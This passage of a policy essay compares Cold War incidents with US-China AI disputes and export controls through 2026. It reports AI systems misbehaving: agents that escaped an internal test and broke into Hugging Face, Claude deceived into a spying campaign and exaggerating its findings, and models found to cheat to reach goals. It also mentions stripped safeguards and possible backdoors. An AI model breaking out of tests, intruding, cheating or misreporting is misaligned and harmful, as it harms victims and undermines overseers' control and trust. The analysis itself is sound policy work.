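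Reagan's measures were much milder than his words. He suspended talks on some minor agreements, declined to renew a transport agreement and kept an existing ban on flights by the Soviet airline Aeroflot. He did not cancel a grain deal the two countries had signed a week before the attack, and he sent his negotiators back to the arms talks in Geneva. Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks on medium-range missiles in November, but that was because new American missiles had begun to arrive in Western Europe.

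Governments then fixed part of the problem. Both countries belonged to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel, which investigated the attack and called a special assembly. On 10 May 1984 the assembly unanimously adopted an amendment to the main aviation treaty requiring states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. The Soviet Union had announced a boycott of the Los Angeles Olympics two days earlier, so warmer relations can't explain why it accepted the amendment, though it gave up very little by doing so. The amendment took effect only in 1998, once enough countries had ratified it.

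In July 1985 the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union also agreed to link their air traffic control centres around the North Pacific, so that controllers could warn each other about a lost plane. This arrangement is probably the closest Cold War match to an incident channel for AI. It did not require the Soviet government to accept the American account of the attack, and it did not address the reconnaissance flights that had caused the confusion. Reagan had also promised airlines free use of GPS, the satellite navigation system then under construction, which needed no Soviet agreement.

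Any country with air defences can make this kind of mistake. In 1988 an American warship mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people.

### Why Chernobyl led to two treaties in five months

Reactor 4 at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a test on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government told the world nothing for two days, until workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout and Sweden demanded an explanation. Reagan criticised Soviet secrecy in a radio address on 4 May. Some Western reports claimed that thousands were already dead, and Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, complained on 14 May of a mountain of lies.

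On 26 September governments nevertheless adopted two conventions at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body in Vienna that both blocs had belonged to since 1957. One requires a country to notify others promptly of an accident that may spread harmful radiation across borders. The other sets out how countries can ask for and give help. Fischer, who wrote the agency's history, says governments prepared and approved the conventions in record time for international agreements.

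The negotiations after Chernobyl moved quickly in large part because of earlier failed efforts. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006) describes how governments worked on a treaty about emergency help in the 1960s and gave up in 1967. The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania revived the idea in 1979, but officials thought a treaty would take too long. The IAEA instead published voluntary guidelines in 1984 and 1985, so negotiators had something to start from after Chernobyl.

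The IAEA also had a leader the Soviet government was willing to meet. Hans Blix, a former Swedish foreign minister, went to Moscow in early May and was the first foreigner to inspect the site, which he viewed from the air. In May and June the IAEA's board approved his staff's plan for the conventions, and experts wrote both texts in July and August. The timing was lucky, because the United States had stopped taking part in the agency's work in 1982, after a vote to reject Israel's credentials, and had returned only in February 1983.

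Fallout gave other countries a reason to take part. Governments had regarded reactor safety as a domestic matter, partly because a power station, unlike a ship or an aeroplane, stays inside one country. That view was hard to maintain after radioactive rain fell across Europe. In August the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Post-Mortem* argued that the accident showed the IAEA needed to pay more attention to reactor safety.

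Western experts, however, did not think their own reactors were likely to fail in the same way. Berthold Moser, a lawyer whose article appears in the 2006 collection, pointed out that the Chernobyl reactor had no protective shield of steel and concrete, and that hardly any other country had licensed such a design. But governments that believed the fault was peculiarly Soviet, and so did not accept the full shared-hazard reading, could still want warning of the next radioactive cloud.

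Soviet disclosure, often given as part of the explanation too, may have made it easier to adopt the IAEA's schemes for notification and emergency help in September, but it can't explain how they came to exist. At a meeting in Vienna from 25 to 29 August, Soviet experts spoke freely about most of the reactor's flaws, although they still tended to blame the operators more than the system. *IAEA Post Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (Gittus, 1986) records that the agency had already drawn up the schemes when the meeting opened. Early political support probably mattered more. On 5 May, leaders of the seven largest Western economies asked for a convention on reporting accidents, and nine days later Gorbachev proposed an international early-warning system.

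The conventions also required little. A country must report where and when an accident happened and how the radiation is likely to spread, but it need not make its reactors safer or admit inspectors. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is optional. Neither convention addresses who was at fault, and no foreign government brought a formal claim against the Soviet Union for the damage. Governments did not adopt a treaty on the safety of power stations until 1994, and that treaty relies on countries reviewing each other's reports and has no strong penalties.

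Fischer notes that accidents in 1975 and 1982 had already revealed major weaknesses in this type of reactor. The new convention would not have required Moscow to report either accident unless radiation might have crossed a border. *Chernobyl: Its Implications for International Atomic Energy Regulation*, a law journal note, recommended extending the convention to all nuclear incidents. Designers of an AI agreement would face the same choice about which incidents to cover. A rule that covers only harm abroad would exclude most of the near misses that other laboratories could learn from.

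The conventions have still been useful. Brazil made the first request for help under the assistance convention in 1987. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* lists 136 parties to the notification convention, including a few international organisations.

### The four shocks compared

| Event | Intent | Concealment | Harm abroad | Existing institution | Result |
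|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sputnik, 1957 | Deliberate, no harm meant | None | None | None for space | Racing |
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Accident in a banned programme | Denied until 1992 | None known | A treaty without inspectors | Accusations, then weak measures in 1986 |
| Flight 007, 1983 | Deliberate, probably mistaken target | Denied for five days, recorders hidden until 1992 | 269 dead | ICAO | Mild penalties, then two air-safety agreements |
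| Chernobyl, 1986 | Accident | Silence for two days, fuller account after four months | Fallout across Europe | IAEA | Two conventions in five months |

Neither intent nor concealment reliably separates the shocks that led to cooperation from those that led to rivalry. The shooting down of flight 007 was the only deliberate killing among them, yet it led to a treaty amendment within nine months, while an accident at Sverdlovsk led to a decade of accusations. The Soviet government also hid the flight's recorders for nine years and still got its agreements.

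Harm abroad and an existing institution fit the outcomes better. Flight 007 and Chernobyl had both, and Sputnik and Sverdlovsk had neither, so the table can't show which of the two mattered. Even both together may not be enough. After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, which nuclear regulators put in the same top category as Chernobyl, governments adopted only a non-binding action plan, although the IAEA still existed and nobody suspected a rival. They may have felt the earlier treaties already covered the problem.

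The agreements were also narrower than most proposals for joint limits on AI, and none required a country to stop developing anything. The ban on attacking airliners limited the use of weapons, but it mainly restated what governments already claimed to believe. The notification convention and the link between air traffic controllers resemble incident channels.

### Did hostility come before the blame?

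The thesis may have cause and effect reversed, because governments that are already hostile may look for something to blame. The order of events gives some idea of which direction is more likely.

Sputnik made an existing race between the United States and the Soviet Union faster and more expensive. Eisenhower had already made long-range missiles a top priority in 1955, the year both governments announced plans for satellites. If an ally such as Britain had launched the first satellite, Congress would probably have welcomed it.

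In the Sverdlovsk case, much of the hostility came before the accusation. President Carter signed SALT II with the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, in June 1979, two months after the leak. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December. In January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on SALT II, halted most grain sales and restricted exports of advanced technology. The anthrax accusation followed in March, so it can't have caused the export controls, and the American warning about SALT II that autumn concerned a treaty that was already stalled. But the evidence had also improved over the winter, so American officials were not simply looking for a grievance. Wampler and Blanton's view that the reports further damaged relations that were already getting worse seems about right.

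In April 1978, five years before the attack on flight 007, a Soviet fighter fired on another lost Korean airliner, flight 902, which came down on a frozen lake in the north-west of the Soviet Union. Two passengers died. Soviet officials sent the survivors home within days, and the American reaction was mild. Relations between the two countries were better in 1978 than in 1983, which supports the idea that rivalry produces blame. The obvious alternative explanation is that Americans were less angry about flight 902 because far fewer people died than the 269 killed on flight 007.

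US-Soviet relations were improving by the time of Chernobyl. Reagan and Gorbachev had met in Geneva in November 1985, and in January 1986, three months before the accident, Gorbachev had proposed abolishing nuclear weapons. The two leaders met again in Reykjavik two weeks after governments adopted the conventions. Better relations could therefore explain both the limited blame and the quick agreement. But the improvement was uneven. In May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would stop observing the SALT II limits, and when delegates adopted the conventions, the American journalist Nicholas Daniloff was facing spying charges in Moscow.

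Hostility doesn't always produce blame. On 29 September 1957, five days before Sputnik, a tank of nuclear waste exploded at a secret Soviet plant near Kyshtym and contaminated a large area. The CIA learned of a serious accident there within a few years but did not publicise it. One suggested reason is that publicity would have hurt the American nuclear industry. If so, the US government passed up a chance to embarrass its rival because it shared the same hazard.

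Rivalry seems to have shaped all four responses, and in the Sverdlovsk case it clearly came before the blame. The 1984 amendment is the best evidence that the state of relations does not fully determine the response, because the two governments agreed on it when relations were very poor. The Sverdlovsk case also suggests that an accusation can make a bad relationship worse, but it does not show by how much.

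Four cases could not prove a rule even if they all supported it. If intent, concealment, harm abroad and existing institutions are each treated as yes or no, there are 16 possible combinations, and the table contains four. Adding good or bad relations makes 32. The cases also influenced each other, since Soviet officials in 1986 could remember how lying about flight 007 had damaged them. These four are also famous partly because of what followed them, while Kyshtym seldom appears in such comparisons because so little followed it. A fairer sample would include every accident that one rival discovered in the other and chose not to mention, some of which are presumably still secret.

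## AI shocks blamed on China and the controls that followed

The United States began restricting sales of AI chips to China before any major AI incident. The Commerce Department announced the controls on 7 October 2022, almost eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Three weeks before the announcement, Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, had said that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in such technologies. Since the government began restricting chips without an incident, it might have tightened the restrictions without one too, so later controls can't all be attributed to blaming China for an incident.

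The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 critical history, lists four main rounds of controls, which came about nine months apart on average. The last was in January 2025, days before the Chinese company DeepSeek startled American investors. Over the next 22 months, the US government tightened the chip controls on about three notable occasions and soon reversed the first. This count is crude because some rules are much bigger than others, but it gives no sign that AI shocks made new controls come faster. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the latest rule, describes the same steady expansion since 2022, "albeit in fits and starts".

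### A spying campaign run through Claude

In mid-September 2025 the American company Anthropic noticed someone using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and a handful of successful intrusions. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, but Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The operators had deceived Claude by posing as employees of security firms who were testing defences. Claude also hindered them by exaggerating its findings and reporting stolen passwords that didn't work.

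Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group. In its short November announcement, it said it had "high confidence" in this, but its full report gave no confidence level and no evidence about who the operators were. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees* collected criticism of the claims. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that people who wanted open-source models regulated out of existence were scaring everyone with dubious studies. Another critic asked Claude whether the report contained any evidence of Chinese state involvement, and Claude replied that it did not. Anthropic said it had not published everything it had.

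The complaint about evidence is fair, but the charge may still be true. Anthropic could see account details and traffic that outsiders could not, and the targets suit espionage better than theft. Investigators often recognise a hacking group by the tools it writes for itself, but that clue was missing here because the operators relied mostly on tools that anyone can download. LeCun also had an interest in the argument, since his employer published open models.

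China's foreign ministry said it was not familiar with the report and that China opposes hacking. The US government's response was mild. The House Homeland Security Committee asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify, and a senior Anthropic researcher appeared at a hearing in December. Anthropic itself took the most concrete measures, banning the accounts, warning the victims and improving its detection.

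Meanwhile, the United States loosened its chip controls. On 8 December, less than four weeks after Anthropic's announcement, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming it would refuse such sales and began reviewing applications case by case (Mayer Brown, 2026). Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) links the change to a summit with President Xi and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

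In this case, a prominent accusation against a rival led to no new export controls and did not prevent a large relaxation of existing ones. It is a limited counterexample because the accuser was a company and the known damage was small. Chip controls would also have been an odd remedy, since the operators were renting an American model and needed no advanced chips.

### Copying American models

Accusations of distillation drew a much stronger official response than the spying had. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect 16 million exchanges with Claude. It also wrote to lawmakers, and TechCentral.ie's *US v China* quotes Anthropic's head of public policy calling the practice "IP theft and industrial espionage".

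In April the White House promised in a memo to help companies build defences and to look for ways to punish offenders, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*. China's embassy objected to "unjustified suppression". That same week the State Department told its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments. Xiao, deputy director of Tsinghua CISS, argued in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* that Washington had turned a technical and legal question into one of national security, and pointed out that American companies had used similar methods on one another.

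Officials made the charge more specific within a week of Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 on 16 July, accusing the company of copying Anthropic's Fable model. But in Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), Michael Kratsios, Trump's technology adviser, accepts distillation as a legitimate way to make smaller, cheaper models and objects only to doing it covertly and on an industrial scale. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said that companies whose copying amounted to theft could face sanctions or be put on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to supply with controlled goods.

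There was little public evidence against Kimi K3. According to Notebookcheck, a Moonshot employee replied that Fable had been public for only 15 days when K3 appeared. That seems too short to collect millions of answers and train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters on them. Moonshot could still have used a smaller number of Fable's answers at the end of training, or relied heavily on older Claude models before that. The timing therefore weakens the charge about Fable more than the general charge against Moonshot.

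Better evidence of dependence on distillation came after Anthropic made it harder. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October the company introduced defences that it said cut the reasoning a customer could extract by 90 to 99 per cent, and that it banned tens of thousands of accounts. In late November, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that the Beijing company Z.ai had fallen behind schedule with its next flagship model. A person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. If so, Z.ai had been relying on distillation, though this is one anonymous account and concerns a different company from Moonshot.

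The Chinese government rejected the whole complaint. On 27 July its commerce ministry accused the United States of "AI hegemony" and double standards and promised to take all necessary measures, according to Global Times' *China slams US' planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry noted that leading American and Chinese models had been released at around the same time, and said American companies had distilled Chinese models too.

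On 8 September three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, issued an advisory that named six Chinese developers and recommended defences. The ministry called it groundless and again threatened countermeasures. Chen and Li (2026) complained that the advisory offered no evidence, in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. Their newspaper, the Global Times, belongs to the Chinese Communist Party. But the two governments could hardly settle such a dispute without account records, which American companies hold and have reasons to keep private.

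Zhou found that by mid-October the government had still not put any laboratory on the Entity List over distillation. It is unclear how much a listing would achieve. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025 for other reasons and has kept releasing models, including the one Hugging Face used to investigate its own breach. The list restricts what Americans may send to a company, and a user who downloads a published model sends the company very little.

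Anthropic's defences probably did more to hinder copying than anything the government had done by then. They work the same way against copying by someone in California, so they would have been worth building whoever was to blame.

### DeepSeek, Kimi and the fear of falling behind

A strong Chinese model can alarm Washington even if nobody in China has done anything wrong, much as Sputnik did. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. It performed close to the best American models at a much lower price, and a week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day.

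The American response was uneven. In April 2025 the government stopped sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls on China, and in July it allowed them again. Officials also considered four measures against Chinese models that year, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026):

- adding several Chinese laboratories to the Entity List
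- issuing a security advisory to discourage American companies from using their models
- making companies that hosted Chinese models guarantee their security and accept liability for breaches
- using powers over domestic supply chains to target the models

Officials who feared that regulation would hold back innovation blocked all four. A former State Department official recalls in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict Chinese AI* that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested R1 within a week of its release, but that the Commerce Department withheld the results for months. One narrow measure became law in December 2025, when the annual defence act ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems.

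Kimi K3 revived the argument in July 2026. It scored near the top of the main benchmarks, cost far less than its American competitors, and came with a promise to publish its weights. Some of the officials who had blocked the earlier measures had left by then, and Axios reported that the administration might ban advanced Chinese models. A ban might not be necessary, since purchasing rules and public pressure could persuade companies to drop the models. Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that the government could create "large amounts of regulatory risk" around using them. David Sacks, who advises the White House from outside, replied that the largest American laboratories wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competitors, and called for an end to the "Kimi Panic".

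The alarm was partly misplaced. A joint evaluation published on 23 July by the American testing centre and the UK's AI Security Institute found that K3 was well behind other leading models in cyber capabilities. No general ban followed. The White House's August framework for testing new models applies to closed models that companies submit voluntarily. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the framework does not cover open models after their release, including Chinese ones.

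Surprise at K3 may have led officials to accuse Moonshot of copying. They had believed that America was comfortably ahead, and copying would explain K3 without their having to admit that a Chinese laboratory had caught up by its own efforts. Anthropic had accused Moonshot months earlier, but K3's release prompted four senior officials to repeat the charge within days.

The security argument became stronger two months later, in September, when an American developer reported that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits, the programs that turn a software flaw into a break-in. Its ability was comparable to that of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) described this finding in a November report written with the House's select committee on China. The report added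 that users can strip the safeguards from such a model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

The same report cites a series of breaches at South Korean banks in late September and early October. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. This was a real AI incident involving Chinese technology, but the use of that technology does not show who the attacker was.

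### What had changed by December 2026

The table lists the main measures and their outcomes. Congress had not finished work on the last two proposals by mid-October, when the evidence on them ends.

| Measure | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on advanced chips for China | October 2022 | In force, often revised |
| Stop to H20 sales | April 2025 | Reversed in July 2025 |
| Four measures against Chinese models | 2025 | Blocked inside the administration |
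| Pentagon ban on DeepSeek's models | December 2025 | Law |
| Case-by-case review of H200 sales | January 2026 | In force; Nvidia had stopped shipping by November |
| Sanctions or listings over distillation | Threatened in July 2026 | None by mid-October |
| Advisory on distillation | September 2026 | Issued, not binding |
| Licences for overseas computing | November 2026 | In force |
| Ban on Chinese models across federal agencies | October 2026 | Bill in the House |
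| Pentagon ban on many more Chinese models | 2026 | Clause in the Senate's defence bill |

The China FIREWALL Act, the bill for federal agencies, would also cover software built on Chinese models. The Senate clause would cover models derived from Chinese ones, so that suppliers could not avoid the rule by renaming them. Both proposals would restrict only what the government buys, so private companies could continue to use Chinese models. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two chambers' defence bills at a point when the full House had passed its version but the Senate's had only got through committee.

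The strictest new measure concerns computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Under a rule in force since 19 November, exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of processing performance, which equals roughly 760 H200 chips. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Officials also fear that some advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand would end up in Chinese hands, so exporters need licences to send them there unless the buyer is American.

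*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) explains this rule by saying that Chinese companies could get round the existing controls by renting chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, mentioned no incident or accusation, and it had begun to close the gap before Kimi K3 existed. According to JBizNews' *U.S. Moves to Block Advanced AI Chips From Reaching Chinese Firms Abroad* (2026), the department said on 31 May that exporters needed licences to send advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies outside China.

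The quarrel over K3 may still have influenced the rule. The bureau said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it, which is unusual for an export control. Bessent, who runs the Treasury, had threatened the Chinese laboratories in July, while Commerce officials had reportedly considered tougher restrictions unworkable. Blame, or the alarm about K3 behind it, may have made the rule broader or led to its being issued earlier.

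The government loosened some controls at the same time. The November rule formally abolished most of a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration had announced in January 2025 and the Trump administration had never enforced. One of the abolished parts would have restricted exports of the weights of certain AI models.

Chip sales also continued through the worst of the dispute. Reuters reported that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips and related products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, which began just after Bessent's threat and included the September advisory. Nvidia then stopped the shipments without saying why. Beijing had also been limiting them. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that ByteDance and Tencent had received their first H200s but had to keep most of their allowance outside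 mainland China.

The measures fit the thesis poorly when China was blamed for spying, and better when the blame came with a fear of losing the lead in AI. Competition for that lead probably explains more of the measures than blame does.

### Who may have AI and what it does

Most of these measures control who may have a model or a chip. A week after K3 appeared, Chatham House objected that they do little about how AI systems behave. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on American chips, in an American data centre, for an American company, so no ban on Chinese models could have stopped them. They also escaped during an internal test, before any review of a finished model would have begun. Chatham House adds that the UK's AI Security Institute had just found that every model it tested would sometimes cheat to reach a goal, wherever its developer was based. Chatham House makes the same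 criticism of Beijing, which offers other countries open models and also talks mainly about who should have access.

This objection is convincing about accidents but less so about attacks. Much of the danger from a model that can help break into power grids depends on whether a hostile government or a criminal group has it. Supporters of controls have three replies, some better supported by evidence than others.

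#### Slowing a hostile user

Controls seem able to slow Chinese developers. The Business Times reported that Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months and expects the interval to grow to twelve months or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Z.ai's delayed flagship model could slip into 2027 for the same reason. These forecasts come from people who want the controls to end, and DeepSeek and Moonshot both produced strong models despite years of restrictions. But Chinese companies rent chips in Malaysia, which suggests they can't get enough at home.

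Slower development does not remove the models that already exist, and it does not help against operators who rent American models, as the group in 2025 did. A ban on American companies using Chinese models would do even less against attackers. The thief who broke into a South Korean bank would have ignored a similar ban there, though it would have stopped the bank from running DeepSeek's model for its customers.

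The committees' case for removing Chinese models is stronger on dependence than on attacks. They compare the models to Huawei equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace. A model is harder to trace than a radio mast because companies can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. It may also contain hidden faults that ordinary tests miss. But a company that has downloaded the weights can keep running them if Beijing cuts off access, whereas a customer of a closed American model relies on the supplier for continued access.

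A ban would also hurt American companies that use Chinese models. These models account for about 60 per cent of American companies' use of OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, according to CTV News. Nearly 200 American start-ups asked the government not to cut off their access. OpenAI and Anthropic, which would gain most from a ban, have lobbied against the cheaper Chinese models. Huang, whose company sold chips to almost everyone, praised the same models. The commercial interests on both sides are a good reason to want independent tests, though they don't prove either side wrong.

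Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes such tests as an alternative. Every model, American or Chinese, would have to pass assessments of cyberattack, bioweapon and loss-of-control risks before companies could offer it in the United States, and testing would continue afterwards. This answers Chatham House's objection, because the rule depends on what a model can do. But it has the same weakness as a ban once a dangerous model's weights are public. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told an AI conference in Shanghai in July that releasing weights is irreversible and that developers should share only models below a threshold of risk. Only Beijing could enforce such a threshold for Chinese models.

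#### Spending a lead on safety

If controls delayed Moonshot's next major model so that it took twelve months instead of six, American laboratories could spend the extra six months testing their own systems without being overtaken. The race model by Emery-Xu and colleagues partly supports this, because a wide gap eases the pressure to cut back on safety. But controls that greatly anger China while slowing it only a little could produce the case that Stafford and colleagues found most dangerous, a capable and hostile rival that is somewhat behind.

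The argument also assumes that the leader would choose to slow down, which the controls do not require. In September Bessent said "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins. An official who believes that will probably want to use extra months to get further ahead.

#### Having something to trade

The last reply is that China will agree to limits only in exchange for something it wants, such as access to chips. One version is to isolate hostile countries until they would do better to accept the bargain offered to everyone else. A Cairo Review article quotes this version and rejects it, arguing that a worldwide agreement on AI safety can't work without China, so shutting China out prevents one. The article also warns that Beijing could take action over Taiwan, where the most advanced chips come from, if it thought American companies were about to win. China also has bargaining power, as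 its restrictions on rare earths showed in 2025.

In July 2026 analysts told Reuters that the threats against Moonshot could derail planned talks on AI. The two governments still reached an agreement in September, though this doesn't show that the threats helped. The clearest bargain so far was over the H200 chip. Trump relaxed the control on it after a summit dominated by tariffs and minerals, so the United States seems to have used its bargaining power on trade rather than AI safety. The chip may be of little use in a second bargain, because Beijing now limits how many H200s Chinese companies can import.

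## AI incidents at American laboratories and the talks with China

On 3 August 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Schneier asked his readers to imagine that the model and the company had been Chinese. "This would be an international crisis," he wrote. He gave no evidence, so the remark is best treated as a hypothesis that the same break-in, with the same five datasets opened and nobody hurt, would have had much larger political consequences if the developer had been Chinese.

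### Would a Chinese agent have caused a crisis?

The mood in Washington that summer makes the hypothesis plausible. Senior officials accused Moonshot of copying within days of Kimi K3's release, although the model had harmed nobody. While the source of the attack on Hugging Face was still unknown, Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) noted that the company's use of a Chinese model to investigate had drawn more attention than the attack.

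But when Chinese operators did use AI to attack American organisations, no crisis followed. The 2025 spying campaign that used Claude led to little more than a congressional hearing, and the American government shelved sanctions over Salt Typhoon, a far more damaging intrusion.

Those were spying operations, which governments are used to. A runaway agent might have frightened American officials more, because they could not have been sure that China had it under control. If a Chinese laboratory had sent a message like OpenAI's of 17 July, which asked whether it was a victim, many Americans would have called the message a lie once the laboratory confessed. The laboratory would probably also have needed its government's permission to confess, and each day of waiting would have looked like a cover-up.

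A public quarrel therefore seems likely, perhaps with sanctions on the laboratory. A crisis between the two governments seems less likely, since American officials threatened Moonshot with sanctions in July and the American president still welcomed Xi to Washington in September.

Schneier's example also changes the nationality of both the model and the company running it. If an American company had lost control of a Chinese open-weight model, officials could have blamed either country. Those who already wanted to ban Chinese models would probably have blamed the model.

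### A mild response in Washington

In the week after the admission, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington to push for the quick release of the company's latest model, according to Axios. The model had just taken part in the attack. The head of a Chinese laboratory would be unlikely to make such a trip.

The government was already considering oversight. *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance* (Hendrix, 2026) mentions reports that it might create a body to judge models before their release, modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, so the breach was at most one reason for it. The testing framework that the White House published in August was voluntary.

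Nvidia responded by launching the Open Secure AI Alliance, and the group's more than 40 members promised to develop and share open security tools. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* traces the alliance to frustration that Hugging Face could not use the best American models against its attacker.

A domestic accident, with no foreigner to blame, led to voluntary tests and more AI for defence. Nobody in the government seems to have used it to argue for joint limits with China. This fits poorly with the thesis that a shared hazard makes such limits more attractive, though the damage may have been too small to change anyone's mind.

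Officials who fear what a model can do may also restrict its export without blaming foreigners. Hendrix notes that earlier in 2026 the American government used export-control directives to restrict Fable and Mythos, two models made by the American company Anthropic, which has since released them.

### Sorting models by nationality

Two days after OpenAI's admission, *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) warned policymakers against dividing models into good and bad by country of origin. If the United States had already banned Chinese models, Hugging Face would have had only American ones, whose safeguards blocked them from processing the evidence.

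Sherman accepts that Chinese models may contain hidden backdoors and that the Chinese government uses AI in ways that threaten American security. But he objects that a ban has drawbacks that nobody notices until an emergency. He wants officials to test models on realistic attack and defence tasks, with help from people who do such work, and to check the assumption that American models are useful to defenders in practice.

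The example is a little weaker than it first looked. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, the writer and interviewer Dwarkesh Patel read the later reports closely and found no evidence that open models provided significant defence during the attack. Hugging Face seems to have used GLM-5.2 mostly to investigate afterwards, although its head of machine learning said the model also helped to contain the attack quickly. Sherman's point holds either way, because a victim needs to know what an intruder took.

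American companies could also address this problem more simply by giving trusted defenders access to models with fewer safeguards, as some already do. Schneier (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, suggests that Hugging Face's French origins probably kept it from getting such access. If he is right, nationality had already affected the response to the breach, to the disadvantage of an American company.

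Schneier's essay also explains why a purely American fix would have limited effect. Most AI rules apply within one country and do not cover models that people run on their own machines. A law that made OpenAI's tests safe would not affect a laboratory in Beijing or Paris running the same tests.

### How Chinese media explained the breach

Some Chinese readers treated the breach as proof that American AI is dangerous. State-led channels on Weibo, a social network, promoted hashtags such as "OpenAI lost control of its model" and "Hugging Face sought help from a Chinese model". Anquan Neican, a cybersecurity think tank, concluded that Chinese models were better at cyber defence. Xinhua, the state news agency, wrote that Z.ai's model had "saved the day". ChinaTalk suggests that Beijing may not have ordered any of this, because nationalism also attracts readers.

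By contrast, the most official technical account blamed no country and proposed no policy. It appeared on 29 August in *Science and Technology Daily*, a newspaper published by China's science ministry, and described the attack from the reports that OpenAI and the outside researchers had released three days earlier. Both had also published Chinese translations, which made the evidence easier to check. The newspaper stressed that no person had ordered the agents to attack, and asked how developers could detect such behaviour in time and stop groups of agents from making each other more dangerous.

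This comes close to treating AI incidents as a shared hazard, but the Chinese experts who took that view mostly wanted better defences. Huang Wenhong, a researcher at an institute under the industry ministry, told the same newspaper that AI must be used to fight AI. He recommended automatic circuit breakers and treating every agent as a possible insider threat. A co-founder of Qihoo 360, a large Chinese security company, said the main lesson was not that domestic models had beaten American ones. He thought companies in security, finance and health care needed models they could run and control themselves, with firm limits on what agents may do. His company sells security products, so it also had a commercial interest in this advice.

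The day after the newspaper's report, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary channel of China's state broadcaster, published an essay about what it called the "American disease". Its main target was Anthropic, which had nothing to do with the breach. The essay argued that Anthropic and its allies sincerely believed their models were democratic and their safety standards were the world's standards, and that this lack of self-doubt was the greatest danger. It attributed the danger to a national way of thinking, whereas the newspaper had described a technical fault.

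The essay did not blame the US government for the breach, so it was not strictly foreign attribution. But it treated the origin of American companies' products as evidence of what those products will do, roughly as some American officials do with Chinese companies' products.

The essay also proposed a scientific definition of safety threats that diplomats could use, one that both countries could accept and that would separate genuine threats from ordinary competition. It argued that Washington had called Chinese models a safety threat because they were cheap and open, and that if American companies wrote the rules, their competitors would always be classed as "unsafe".

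The request for a definition is reasonable, and accepting it would not require either side to admit fault. It could also be a way to delay, since two governments can argue about a definition for years. A useful definition would describe behaviour that both countries can test for, such as an agent leaving its test environment. It would then apply to OpenAI's prototype and to any Chinese model that did the same thing. Cases involving openness are harder, because American officials regard the release of a powerful model's weights as a danger in itself, while Chinese officials present it as a service to other countries.

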